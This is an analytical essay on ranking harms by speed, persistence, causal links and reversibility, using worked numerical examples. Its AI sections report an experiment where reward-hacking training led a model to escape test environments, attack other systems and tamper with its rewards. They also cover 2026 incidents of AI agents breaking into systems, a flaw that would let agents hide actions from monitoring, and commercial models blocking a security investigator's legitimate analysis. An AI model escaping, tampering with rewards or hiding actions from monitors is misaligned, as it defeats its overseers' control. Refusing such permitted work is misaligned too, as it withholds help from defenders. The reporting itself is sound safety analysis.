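Organisations can shorten these delays. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. The commercial AI models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers, and it now advises others to have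 one ready before an attack.

### Counting speed twice

Suppose one outbreak has 10 cases and doubles every 3 days, while another has 80 cases and doubles every 12 days. If the response takes 12 days, both end with 160 cases. An analyst who measures severity by residual loss, which already allows for the response, gives them the same rank. If she then adds points to the first outbreak for being fast, she counts its speed twice, because the 160 cases already reflect its fast growth.

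Another analyst measures severity by the number of people who are ill today. He mistakenly ranks the second outbreak eight times as high because he leaves out what happens before the response works. Accounting for speed corrects this omission, and it also corrects the omission of an analyst who records how bad each outbreak would become if nobody ever responded. Two outbreaks that both start with 10 cases and could each infect the whole town tie on that measure, although the response would hold the slow one to 20 cases and the fast one to 160.

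Before adding speed to a ranking, we need to know what the severity figure already includes. Even where a correction is needed, adding a few points for speed, as some business formulas for "risk velocity" do, will only roughly match the growth factor. Those points also leave out the response time, and we can learn little from speed without it.

An analyst can underestimate a fast harm even when she uses residual loss. In the example, she assumed the response would take exactly 12 days. If instead it is equally likely to take 6 days or 18, the average is still 12, but the fast outbreak ends with either 40 cases or 640, an average of 340. The slow one ends with about 113 or 226, an average of 170. The fast outbreak now causes twice as many cases on average, although the two were equal when the response time was fixed. This is because a late response adds far more cases to a fast outbreak than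 an early one saves. That is the best reason I can find in the arithmetic for taking speed seriously, but it belongs in the estimate of residual loss, and adding a speed score afterwards would count it twice.

Speed can also change how many cases a measure prevents. If the response is certain to take 12 days, both outbreaks end with 160 cases, but responding one day sooner prevents 33 cases in the fast outbreak and only 9 in the slow one. Preventing one of today's cases means 16 fewer cases by day 12 in the fast outbreak and 2 fewer in the slow one. If the measures cost the same, the fast outbreak should get the money. This doesn't count speed twice, because we are now comparing actions rather than the size of the harms. But the measures may not cost the same, since a hospital already working at full capacity might find it very hard to respond a day sooner.

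### Prevention, response and resilience

Often the more useful question about a fast harm is what kind of measure can stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen at all. Response keeps it from growing into a global one. Resilience helps some people survive and rebuild even if the response fails. A risk has to get through every layer to cause extinction, so its probability is

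p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g the chance that it then becomes global despite the response, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Speed mainly affects g. Suppose two dangers each have c = 10% and e = 10%. The faster one has g = 90%, because there is hardly any time to respond, and the slower one has g = 30%. Their chances of causing extinction are 0.9% and 0.3%, so the faster danger is three times as likely to kill everyone. An analyst who has estimated g properly has already counted the danger's speed.

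Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one we can halve the most times with a given amount of money. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. In their example, a large asteroid would do global damage almost as soon as it hit, and money spent on reacting then would do little good. It is better to find and deflect asteroids beforehand, and to secure food production in case one hits anyway. The speed of an asteroid's damage is therefore a reason to work on prevention and resilience, and only indirectly a reason to rank asteroids above other dangers.

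Other harms leave more opportunity to respond. Some grow enormously in one or two steps. A few people in a chain of command could start a nuclear war, for example. Such harms offer few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would prevent most of the damage, so planners should identify those steps in advance. Others, such as epidemics, spread through many small steps. For these, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, contingency plans that people can carry out quickly, and a response that the harm can't disable. A plan for a power cut, for instance, shouldn't be stored only on a computer.

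The dam shows how the right measure can change. If there are only two hours' warning and evacuation takes six, the council should strengthen the dam or move houses out of the valley. If sirens and better roads could cut the evacuation to one hour, improving the response might be the cheapest way to save lives, even though the dam would break just as fast.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't settle how to divide money between different risks. They also leave out how the layers affect each other. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Their advice to fund all three layers depends on a fairly large budget, since a small one may run out before another layer becomes a better use of money. Their work therefore gives much stronger support for using speed to choose measures than for using it to rank risks.

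### Slow harms that never force a decision

People may take longer to respond to a harm because it is slow, although the discussion so far has assumed the same response time for fast and slow harms. An outbreak that fills a hospital forces people to make decisions that week, while a poison that shortens lives over 30 years may never force a decision in any particular week. Builders and manufacturers used asbestos widely before people understood that it caused illness, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for decades before realising that this was changing the climate.

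The literary scholar Rob Nixon called such cases "slow violence" in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He meant harms such as toxic waste, deforestation and the radioactive remains of wars, which spread over years and large areas. Newspapers and politicians react to events, especially ones with dramatic pictures, and these harms produce few such events. Many of the victims are poor and have little influence. By the time illnesses appear, it can be hard to prove what caused them, and the company responsible may have left. Each of these factors lengthens the response time or prevents a response altogether.

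The geographer Thom Davies questioned part of this account in *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (2019), which draws on research among people living near petrochemical plants in Louisiana. Nixon describes slow violence as happening out of sight, but Davies asks who can't see it. The residents knew about the pollution and had watched its effects for years. If Davies is right, more monitoring may not help much, because the delay comes from officials who don't act on what the residents already know.

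Slow harms can sometimes get a fast response. Damage to the ozone layer had built up over decades when British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible. Nixon's account can partly explain the quick response, since a hole in the sky is a far more striking image than most slow harms provide. The example still shows that we need evidence about the particular case before assuming that a slow harm will get a slow response.

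Nixon's argument gives anyone ranking risks a reason to check the estimated response rather than assume that people will act because they have plenty of time. Suppose a planner expects a town to clean its water within 5 years because the harm is slow and well understood, but similar towns have taken 30. At 20 deaths a year, the expected loss is 600 deaths, not 100. After that correction, adding extra weight for slowness would again be double counting.

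### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could gradually and permanently lose control of its future as companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but even more because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

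If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose to firms that don't. Less money will go to workers, so companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

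In an outbreak, a town's doctors can still treat patients on day 12, even if there are 16 times as many. But the harm in gradual disempowerment is that people lose the power they would need to respond, so responding takes longer as the harm grows, and past some point there may be no response that works.

The usual warning signs might also be misleading. People could become richer for years, with strong economic growth, while their share of control shrank. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A voter who judged the situation by her pay would see no reason to worry until late in the process.

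Gradual loss of control might end quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A single speed score can't describe a harm that builds for decades and then finishes in months. Much of the remedy the paper describes comes after AI is already in wide use, and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

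There are good objections to the scenario. It has little direct evidence so far, and the labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite stayed stable through a century of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI might do nearly all mental work. The rest of their argument depends on this prediction about AI's abilities and costs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while economies still needed a lot of human work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

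Another objection is that mass unemployment is hard to miss, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power would by then be shaping politics. This answer only works if companies' influence grows faster than voters' anger, and they give a mechanism for that but no estimate of its strength. AI assistants loyal to their users might also warn them in time, but Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because competition would still push people out. That seems right for a single worker, who can get excellent advice and still be too expensive to hire, but it is less convincing for a government, which can change the rules of the competition.

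Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Such a measure would be most useful if governments decided in advance what they would do at a given level. A law could require new taxes on AI profits once labour's share of income fell below 50%, so that governments didn't wait for a crisis before acting.

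## Earlier harms as causes of later ones

An earlier harm can also deserve priority because it helps to cause a worse one later. Suppose illness from the bad water costs the region so much that the council puts off repairing the dam. Cleaning the water would then protect the people below the dam as well. People who use this argument are claiming roughly this:

1. The earlier harm makes the later one more likely or more severe.
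2. Preventing the earlier harm would undo that effect.
3. Preventing the earlier harm avoids more loss in total than spending the same money directly on the later harm.
4. So the money should go to the earlier harm.

Causes come before their effects, so only the earlier of two harms can gain weight by causing the other. But how much earlier it comes makes no difference. A harm that weakens a government ten years before a war counts no more than one that weakens it just as much ten days before.

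### What a causal link is worth

Suppose harm A has a 50% chance of happening and would cause a direct loss of 10. Harm B would cause a loss of 10,000. B's chance is 1% if A doesn't happen and 1.2% if it does, so its overall chance is 1.1%. Preventing A avoids an expected loss of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2% × 10,000 = 5 + 10 = 15

Only 5 of this is A's direct loss, so the link to B triples the value of preventing A. But suppose the same money could instead pay for a programme that cuts B's overall chance from 1.1% to 0.9%. That would avoid a loss of 0.2% × 10,000 = 20, so the programme should get the money even though A helps to cause B.

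This result depends on very small differences in probability. If A raised B's chance to 1.3%, preventing A would also be worth 20. If A raised it only to 1.01%, preventing A would be worth 5.5, and the link would hardly matter. A tenth of a percentage point here is worth as much as A's whole direct loss, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. An advocate can therefore make almost any present harm look important by linking it to a large enough catastrophe.

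The link may also not be causal. Wars might be more common after border clashes only because hostile governments tend to have both. In that case, a fence that stopped the clashes would not change the hostility or the chance of war. Preventing A would save only 5 if a common cause like this explained the whole rise in B's chance from 1% to 1.2%, and 10 if it explained half the rise.

Even if A does contribute to B, preventing A isn't necessarily the cheapest way to reduce B. The example assumes that preventing A costs the same as the programme against B. If the programme cost twice as much, the same money would save 10 when spent on the programme and 15 when spent on preventing A, so A should come first. Another option is to leave A alone and break the link between A and B. For example, a hotline between two governments might keep a border clash from raising the chance of war. Breaking the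 link would save 10, and if it cost a quarter as much as preventing A, it would be the best use of the money.

The two savings also overlap, so adding 15 and 20 would overstate what the measures achieve together. If the programme cuts B's chance by the same proportion whether or not A happens, preventing A is worth only about 13 once the programme is in place, because B is already less likely.

### Existential risk factors

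Toby Ord's work on existential risk includes a way to measure how much an earlier harm adds to later risk. He treats the harm as a risk factor and compares the current total existential risk with what it would be if that factor were as low as possible. Public health researchers similarly estimate how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked.

A risk factor can outrank many direct risks on this measure. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for a tenth of a total risk of one in six, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 160 times his estimate for all natural risks together. But his estimates for engineered pandemics, AI and other dangers that a war would make worse already include those points, so adding them to the total would count them twice. The comparison also has to describe what would happen if the factor were removed, because a century with a great-power war might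 be more dangerous partly for other reasons, such as rapid progress in weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply Ord's idea to AI systems that already existed or were close to use. They propose that such systems can raise the risk of nuclear war, pandemics, climate catastrophe and permanent dictatorship, and can also make it harder to develop more advanced AI safely. They draw these paths as a diagram with arrows from current AI through its social effects to each catastrophe. The early steps usually have much better support than the later ones:

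| Path | Evidence they cite for the early steps | Later step that remains a conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | In 2016, Russian operatives used Facebook's feed algorithm to gather like-minded users and spread disinformation among them | Divided politicians and a misinformed public fail to deal with an existential risk |
| Surveillance | Governments in every major region, including democracies, use AI to watch their citizens | A repressive regime becomes global and permanent |
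| Arms race | American officials describe AI as a contest with China | Rivals neglect safety or start a nuclear war |
| Energy use | Training one language model emitted about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide | The emissions noticeably change the chance of climate catastrophe |

A well-measured link can still be tiny, as in the energy path. The world emits more than 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the 300 tonnes from training one model is less than one part in 100 million. Newer models take far more energy to train, but even a thousand times as much carbon would be under one part in 100,000. An analyst would need the total for AI as a whole, which is much larger than the emissions from one training run.

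The other paths have no numbers. Suppose, using made-up figures, that AI raises the chance of a severe crisis between two powers by 10 percentage points, such a crisis raises the chance of nuclear war by 1 percentage point, and a nuclear war has a 10% chance of ruining humanity's future. AI then adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.01 percentage points, to existential risk. The same multiplication applies to any chain, so each extra step shrinks the effect. Arrows on a diagram don't show how large the effect is.

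In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, arrows run from tension between states to five of the six sources of risk, so they tentatively suggest studying that tension first. They call conclusions based on counting arrows "speculative at best", because one strong arrow could matter more than five weak ones. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as help with detecting cyberattacks. The diagram therefore gives good reasons to investigate particular links, but it can't show whether current AI raises existential risk on balance.

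### Small harms that build up

Present harms might also combine to cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to disaster. On the "decisive" route, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller AI harms interact over years and weaken economies, governments and public trust. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this route needs a final shock, which a healthier society could have survived, to cause an irreversible collapse.

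Kasirzadeh uses a scenario set in 2040 to illustrate how earlier harms can cause later ones. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

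Several of the mechanisms have precedents. The failure of one power station has cut off electricity across large areas, and small trading errors have set off chains of automated trades. Some democratic governments have used spyware against their opponents. But the full sequence is a thought experiment, and the job losses are an assumption rather than a forecast. Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to find the critical thresholds and to test models of how the harms interact.

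One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly. It is weaker support for the claim that recovery would be impossible, because connections between countries also helped them recover, through trade and shared research.

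Deciding which harms to prevent is also difficult, because it depends on how many are needed to cause a collapse. If a collapse requires five kinds of harm at once, people should prevent whichever is cheapest to prevent, since removing any one would avert it, but if any two are enough, the collapse would still happen with one of the five removed. Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that the interactions are too complex to predict, by calling for close monitoring of how harms combine. That answer is a good reason to pay for monitoring, but it gives little guidance on how highly to rank each harm until someone has measured the thresholds.

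Research on *polycrisis*, a set of crises that feed into one another, uses a similar model outside AI. In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish slow stresses, such as climate change or rising inequality, from sudden triggers, such as an invasion or a bank failure. A stress makes a system fragile, and a trigger pushes it into crisis. Crises in different systems can share a stress, one can set off another, or they can make each other worse. When two crises only share a stress, preventing the earlier one won't prevent the later one.

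The food crisis of 2022 fits this model fairly well, and there is good evidence for both the stress and the trigger. Pandemic disruption and expensive energy had already pushed world food prices to a record before Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have had much effect. The invasion then disrupted exports from two of the world's largest grain suppliers, and prices rose further in March.

The next link is harder to measure. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency that year, and protesters drove out its president. More expensive imports made the crisis worse, but they weren't the only cause. The government had also cut taxes in 2019 and banned imports of chemical fertiliser in 2021, and the pandemic had stopped most tourism, so it is hard to say how much of the crisis lower food prices would have prevented. No crisis like this has ever led to a permanent global collapse.

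The stress model does provide one good reason to work on slow harms early. Suppose a fragile society faces ten possible triggers a year, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, and any one would cause a crisis. The chance of a crisis that year is 65%. Preventing one trigger lowers it only to 61%, because nine others remain. Making the society robust enough to survive half of all triggers lowers it to 40%. So reducing a slow stress can be much more useful than preventing the next shock if many different shocks could do the same damage.

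### An experiment on one causal link

Researchers can sometimes test whether an earlier harm causes a later one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for a flaw in reinforcement learning, a type of training in which an AI model tries out actions and receives rewards for success. If a task is badly designed, the model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic suspected that such cheating, a fairly minor harm during training, makes models more willing to do serious damage later.

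Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, some of them modelled on the summer's break-ins, the trained model tended to escape its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It would also tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

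This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and kept the starting model the same. It supports fixing bad training tasks even when the cheating itself does no damage. But Anthropic ran the study itself, and another AI model simulated all the systems under attack. All 80 tasks also had the flaw, whereas Anthropic had found problems in just over 10% of tasks in its normal training, and not all of those involved cheating. The experiment therefore shows that the link can exist, but not how much a normal amount of cheating contributes to real attacks.

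### When an early harm is a warning

An early harm can also make a later one less likely, because people learn from it. Suppose A would shock governments into taking precautions that lower B's chance from 1% to 0.8%. Preventing A would then save a direct loss of 5 but add 0.5 × 0.2% × 10,000 = 10 to the expected loss from B, leaving the world worse off on balance. The two effects would cancel out if A lowered B's chance to 0.9% instead.

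The calculation shows that an analyst should also count the ways in which an early harm makes later ones less likely. It doesn't show that people should let A happen. They may be able to learn the same lesson without it, from a test, a near miss or somebody else's accident. Many people would also think it wrong to sacrifice some people as a warning to others, even if doing so reduced the expected total harm.

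A harm is a useful warning only if people notice it, understand its cause and still have the means to respond. It must also resemble the later danger closely enough for the same precautions to help. People who survive several near misses may instead draw the wrong lesson and conclude that the danger was never serious.

### The training pauses of 2026

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 are a test of the warning effect, since both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices afterwards. The details below come mainly from the companies themselves, in Anthropic's August post and OpenAI's posts *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* cover the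 end of the September pause.

| Change | Reason the company gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | It began releasing Astra in early September |
| Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests | Outside tests resumed under new rules, and so did most training |
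| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | A model in training had reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| OpenAI cut its most advanced training off from the live internet | The July and September incidents | The rule was still in force in November |

Anthropic's response is the clearest evidence of a warning effect. The company says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, that review began two days after the disclosure. The earliest incident the review found had gone unnoticed for about three months, and might have gone unnoticed for much longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

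OpenAI's August pause is weaker evidence. The company had decided on 7 August that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical", which could have led to a pause even if its agents had never attacked anyone. An anonymous source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the Hugging Face breach had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely, but this claim is hard to check.

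Some people in the industry instead credited the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. But the incidents had prompted the letter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. If the letter did lead to the pauses, the warning from the incidents worked partly through it.

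The companies might have made some of these changes anyway. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and began moving some 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These smaller warnings had led to precautions before anyone knew about the break-ins. But the precautions largely did not cover tests run by outside groups, where Anthropic's incidents occurred. The later warning was useful because it revealed this gap, which the earlier ones had not.

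The new precautions require substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's release began only weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI cut back elsewhere. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

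It is harder to tell whether the changes made a later harm less likely. The September incident happened two months after the Hugging Face breach, so the first round of fixes didn't stop another model from reaching the internet, though it may have limited the damage. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from that monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by late October.

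Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules, but it says that finding the worst behaviour before a model's release remains difficult. All this evidence is about small incidents, and nobody has shown how much the changes reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, which might involve a much more capable model and a different kind of failure.

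### How long a lesson lasts

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits on its pace rather than ad hoc decisions. His concern is reasonable, because organisations can forget a warning even after a fatal accident.

NASA's space shuttle Challenger, for example, exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch they argued for a delay, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and NASA had taken this as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

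NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months, redesigned the joints that held the seals, and set up a new safety office. The new joints never caused another accident, but over time NASA became less willing to stop and listen to worried engineers. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more people. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without disaster, and managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures behind the loss of Challenger.

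Some of the 2026 changes are more like the new joints, in that they keep working after people have stopped thinking about the failure that prompted them. Cutting off a training system's internet access, for example, remains effective as long as nobody restores the connection. A company's willingness to pause is more fragile, because managers have to decide to pause each time, often while competitors are catching up.

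An analyst who counts a warning as a benefit therefore needs to estimate how long it will influence people. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and a warning halves that chance for as long as people remember it. The warning removes about 0.2 percentage points of risk in total if they remember it for 4 years, and about 1 point if they remember it for 20. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, the warning is worth 20 in the first case and 100 in the second, even though its effect in the first year is the same.

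## Harms that last or cannot be undone

Many people would deal first with a harm that will last for generations or that nobody will be able to undo. These are different properties, and people often confuse both with a third, that the harm gets more expensive to repair the longer it is left.

Greenhouse gases cause lasting harm. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that their concentrations would take many years to fall even if governments cut emissions drastically. Some harms can become more expensive to repair. Cleaning a contaminated field might cost a council 1 million while it is empty, but 30 million once people have built houses on it. The extinction of a species is the usual example of a loss that nobody can repair.

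A harm can have one of these properties without the others. Soot may stay on a cathedral for centuries, but removing it costs about the same in any decade. The council can always clean the field, although doing so gets more expensive over time. Irreversibility also has degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from an economic guide to environmental decisions, notes that a new forest can grow on cleared land, although its ecology will differ, and that scientists may one day recreate extinct species.

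We can't infer from any of these properties when a harm will begin. A bird species that dies out in 2130 is as permanently lost as one that dies out in 2030. Rising repair costs are a good reason to clean the field soon after a leak, even if the leak happens in 2060. An earlier start does add to the damage if the damage continues until a fixed date. A permanent loss of 1 unit a year adds up to 70 by 2100 if it begins in 2030, and to 40 if it begins in 2060. But a count of total damage already includes those 30 extra years.

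Persistence therefore belongs in the estimate of severity. In Pindyck's model of pollution, a fixed share of the pollutant disappears each year. Without discounting, the total damage from one release is

total damage = initial yearly damage / share that disappears each year

If 10% of the remaining harm disappears each year, the total damage is 10 times the first year's damage, and if 1% disappears, it is 100 times. Discounting at 3% a year would reduce these multiples to about 8 and 25. An analyst who has counted the damage this way shouldn't add points for persistence, because the total already includes it.

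When a decision can't be reversed, people also lose the chance to change it in light of what they learn later. That loss can matter, and even a full count of the damage may leave it out.

### The value of keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought this idea into economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a paper of the same year. Fisher restates the basic model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A landowner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent. In the first period the owner doesn't know which choice will bring the greater benefit later, but by the second period she does.

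In an OECD example, preserving a forest in both of two periods is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it in the first period and clearing it in the second is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to preserve the forest in both periods is worth 190 on average. An owner who waits to find out can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, so she gets either 320 or 140, an average of 230. Clearing the forest now therefore makes sense only if doing so is worth more than 230, but someone who ignored the chance to wait would require only 190.

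The gain from being able to decide after learning more is called *option value*. (Environmental economists often say "quasi-option value", because "option value" has another meaning in their field.) Option value can't be negative, since an owner who learns nothing useful can still do what she would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn, so an owner who will know no more next year than she does now gains nothing by waiting.

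Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to spend a year learning about the improvement at more than 75% of what they were willing to pay for the improvement itself. The sample was small, and people may not actually pay what they say they would in a survey.

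### Acting now or waiting to learn

Waiting keeps both options open in the forest example, but waiting to act on a possible harm may remove the chance to repair it.

Suppose a council suspects that a chemical is leaking towards a lake. A barrier would cost 2 million now and would prevent any damage. There is a 30% chance that the leak is real and will do 10 million of damage. If the council waits a year, it will learn whether the leak is real. If it is, and repair is still possible, a clean-up costing 4 million will prevent the whole loss.

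If repair will certainly remain possible, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 million, so the council should wait. If repair will certainly become impossible, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3 million, so the council should build the barrier. The two cases differ only in the chance of repair.

Usually the council won't be certain either way. Let q be the chance that it loses the option to repair during the wait. The expected cost of waiting, in millions, is

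0.3 × [4(1 − q) + 10q] = 1.2 + 1.8q

This exceeds the barrier's cost of 2 million when q is above about 0.44. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the leak is to be real. If that chance is 40%, the council should act when q is above about 0.17. If it is 20%, waiting would cost only as much as the barrier even if the repair option were certain to be lost.

The amount of damage also matters, so a small irreversible harm can deserve less attention than a large reversible one. If the leak would do only 5 million in damage, waiting would cost at most 1.5 million, so the council should wait even if the damage would be permanent.

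A harm that people can always repair may still justify acting now if the repair gets expensive enough. With q at zero, the barrier is cheaper if a clean-up next year would cost more than about 6.7 million, or if the clean-up still costs 4 million but the leak does more than about 2.7 million of damage before the clean-up is finished.

The case for acting now depends on the chance that repair will become impossible during the wait. If the lake would stay repairable for another five years and become unrepairable in the sixth, that later loss gives the council no reason to build the barrier this year, provided it can decide again next year.

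### When the precaution is irreversible

The main objection is that people may be unable to undo the precaution either. In the example, the barrier has a 70% chance of turning out to be unnecessary, and the council can't get its money back. Economists call such spending a *sunk cost*. Pindyck describes a power company that has to install equipment to clean its smoke. If scientists later find that the pollution does little damage, the company still can't recover the money.

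Option value then favours waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this argument about business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, so the factory has to earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as the cost of building. Fisher shows that this model has the same mathematical form as the one for the forest. Adopting a safety measure can therefore be as much like building the factory as like preserving the forest.

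Pindyck calculates how much uncertainty raises the benefit needed to justify a policy whose entire cost is sunk. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy is justified as soon as the damage it prevents is worth more than the policy costs. In Pindyck's model, where the cost of the damage changes unpredictably over time, the prevented damage must be worth twice what the policy costs if the discount rate is 4%, the cost of the damage has no upward trend, and its random changes are about 20% a year. With changes of 40% a year, the prevented damage must be worth about 3.7 times what the policy costs.

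If a pollutant lasts longer, the policy becomes worthwhile at a lower yearly cost of damage, but the factor doesn't change. However, this version of the model assumes that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, so it leaves out thresholds such as those for the loss of ice sheets. Such thresholds are the main reason to fear losing the chance to act.

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) studies the conflict between the two kinds of irreversibility. People who expect to learn more might emit less today, in case the pollution does permanent damage, or spend less on controls, in case they prove unnecessary. In an earlier model of Kolstad's that Pindyck describes, faster learning justifies lower emissions today as long as none of the cost of cutting them is sunk. If some of it is, faster learning could justify either lower or higher emissions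 today.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, question how far the argument applies to climate change. Some economists had claimed that the prospect of better information justifies larger cuts in emissions now. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet the general conditions under which theorists had proved such a result. The claim could still be true, and they derive a different condition under which it holds. One reason the forest may be a poor guide is that its owner can't undo the clearing, whereas people who emit too much this decade can partly make up for it by emitting less in the next.

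More uncertainty doesn't always favour waiting. Pindyck's factor comes from uncertainty about what the damage will cost, but Saphores and Carr model uncertainty about how the environment will change. They find that the two irreversibilities conflict when this second uncertainty is small, but that people should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough.

### What decides between them

The lake example can include both kinds of irreversibility. Let p be the chance that the harm is real, H the loss if nobody repairs it, and F the cost of repairing it later. Let C be the cost of the precaution, and R the amount people get back if the precaution proves unnecessary. Acting now is better if

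C − (1 − p)R < p[(1 − q)F + qH]

The left side is the expected cost of acting now, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting. R is negative if the precaution goes on costing money after people learn that they didn't need it, as a law that nobody can repeal might. If the other numbers stay as before, the council's decision depends on R in this way:

| If the leak proves not to be real | Expected cost of acting now | Act now if q is above |
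|---|---|---|
| The council recovers 1.5 million | 0.95 million | 0 (always act now) |
| The council recovers 1 million | 1.3 million | 0.06 |
| The council recovers nothing | 2 million | 0.44 |
| The barrier costs a further 1 million | 2.7 million | 0.83 |

Before people delay a precaution because it might be a mistake, they should check whether they can make it easier to undo. For example, renting a temporary barrier could be better than waiting or building a permanent one.

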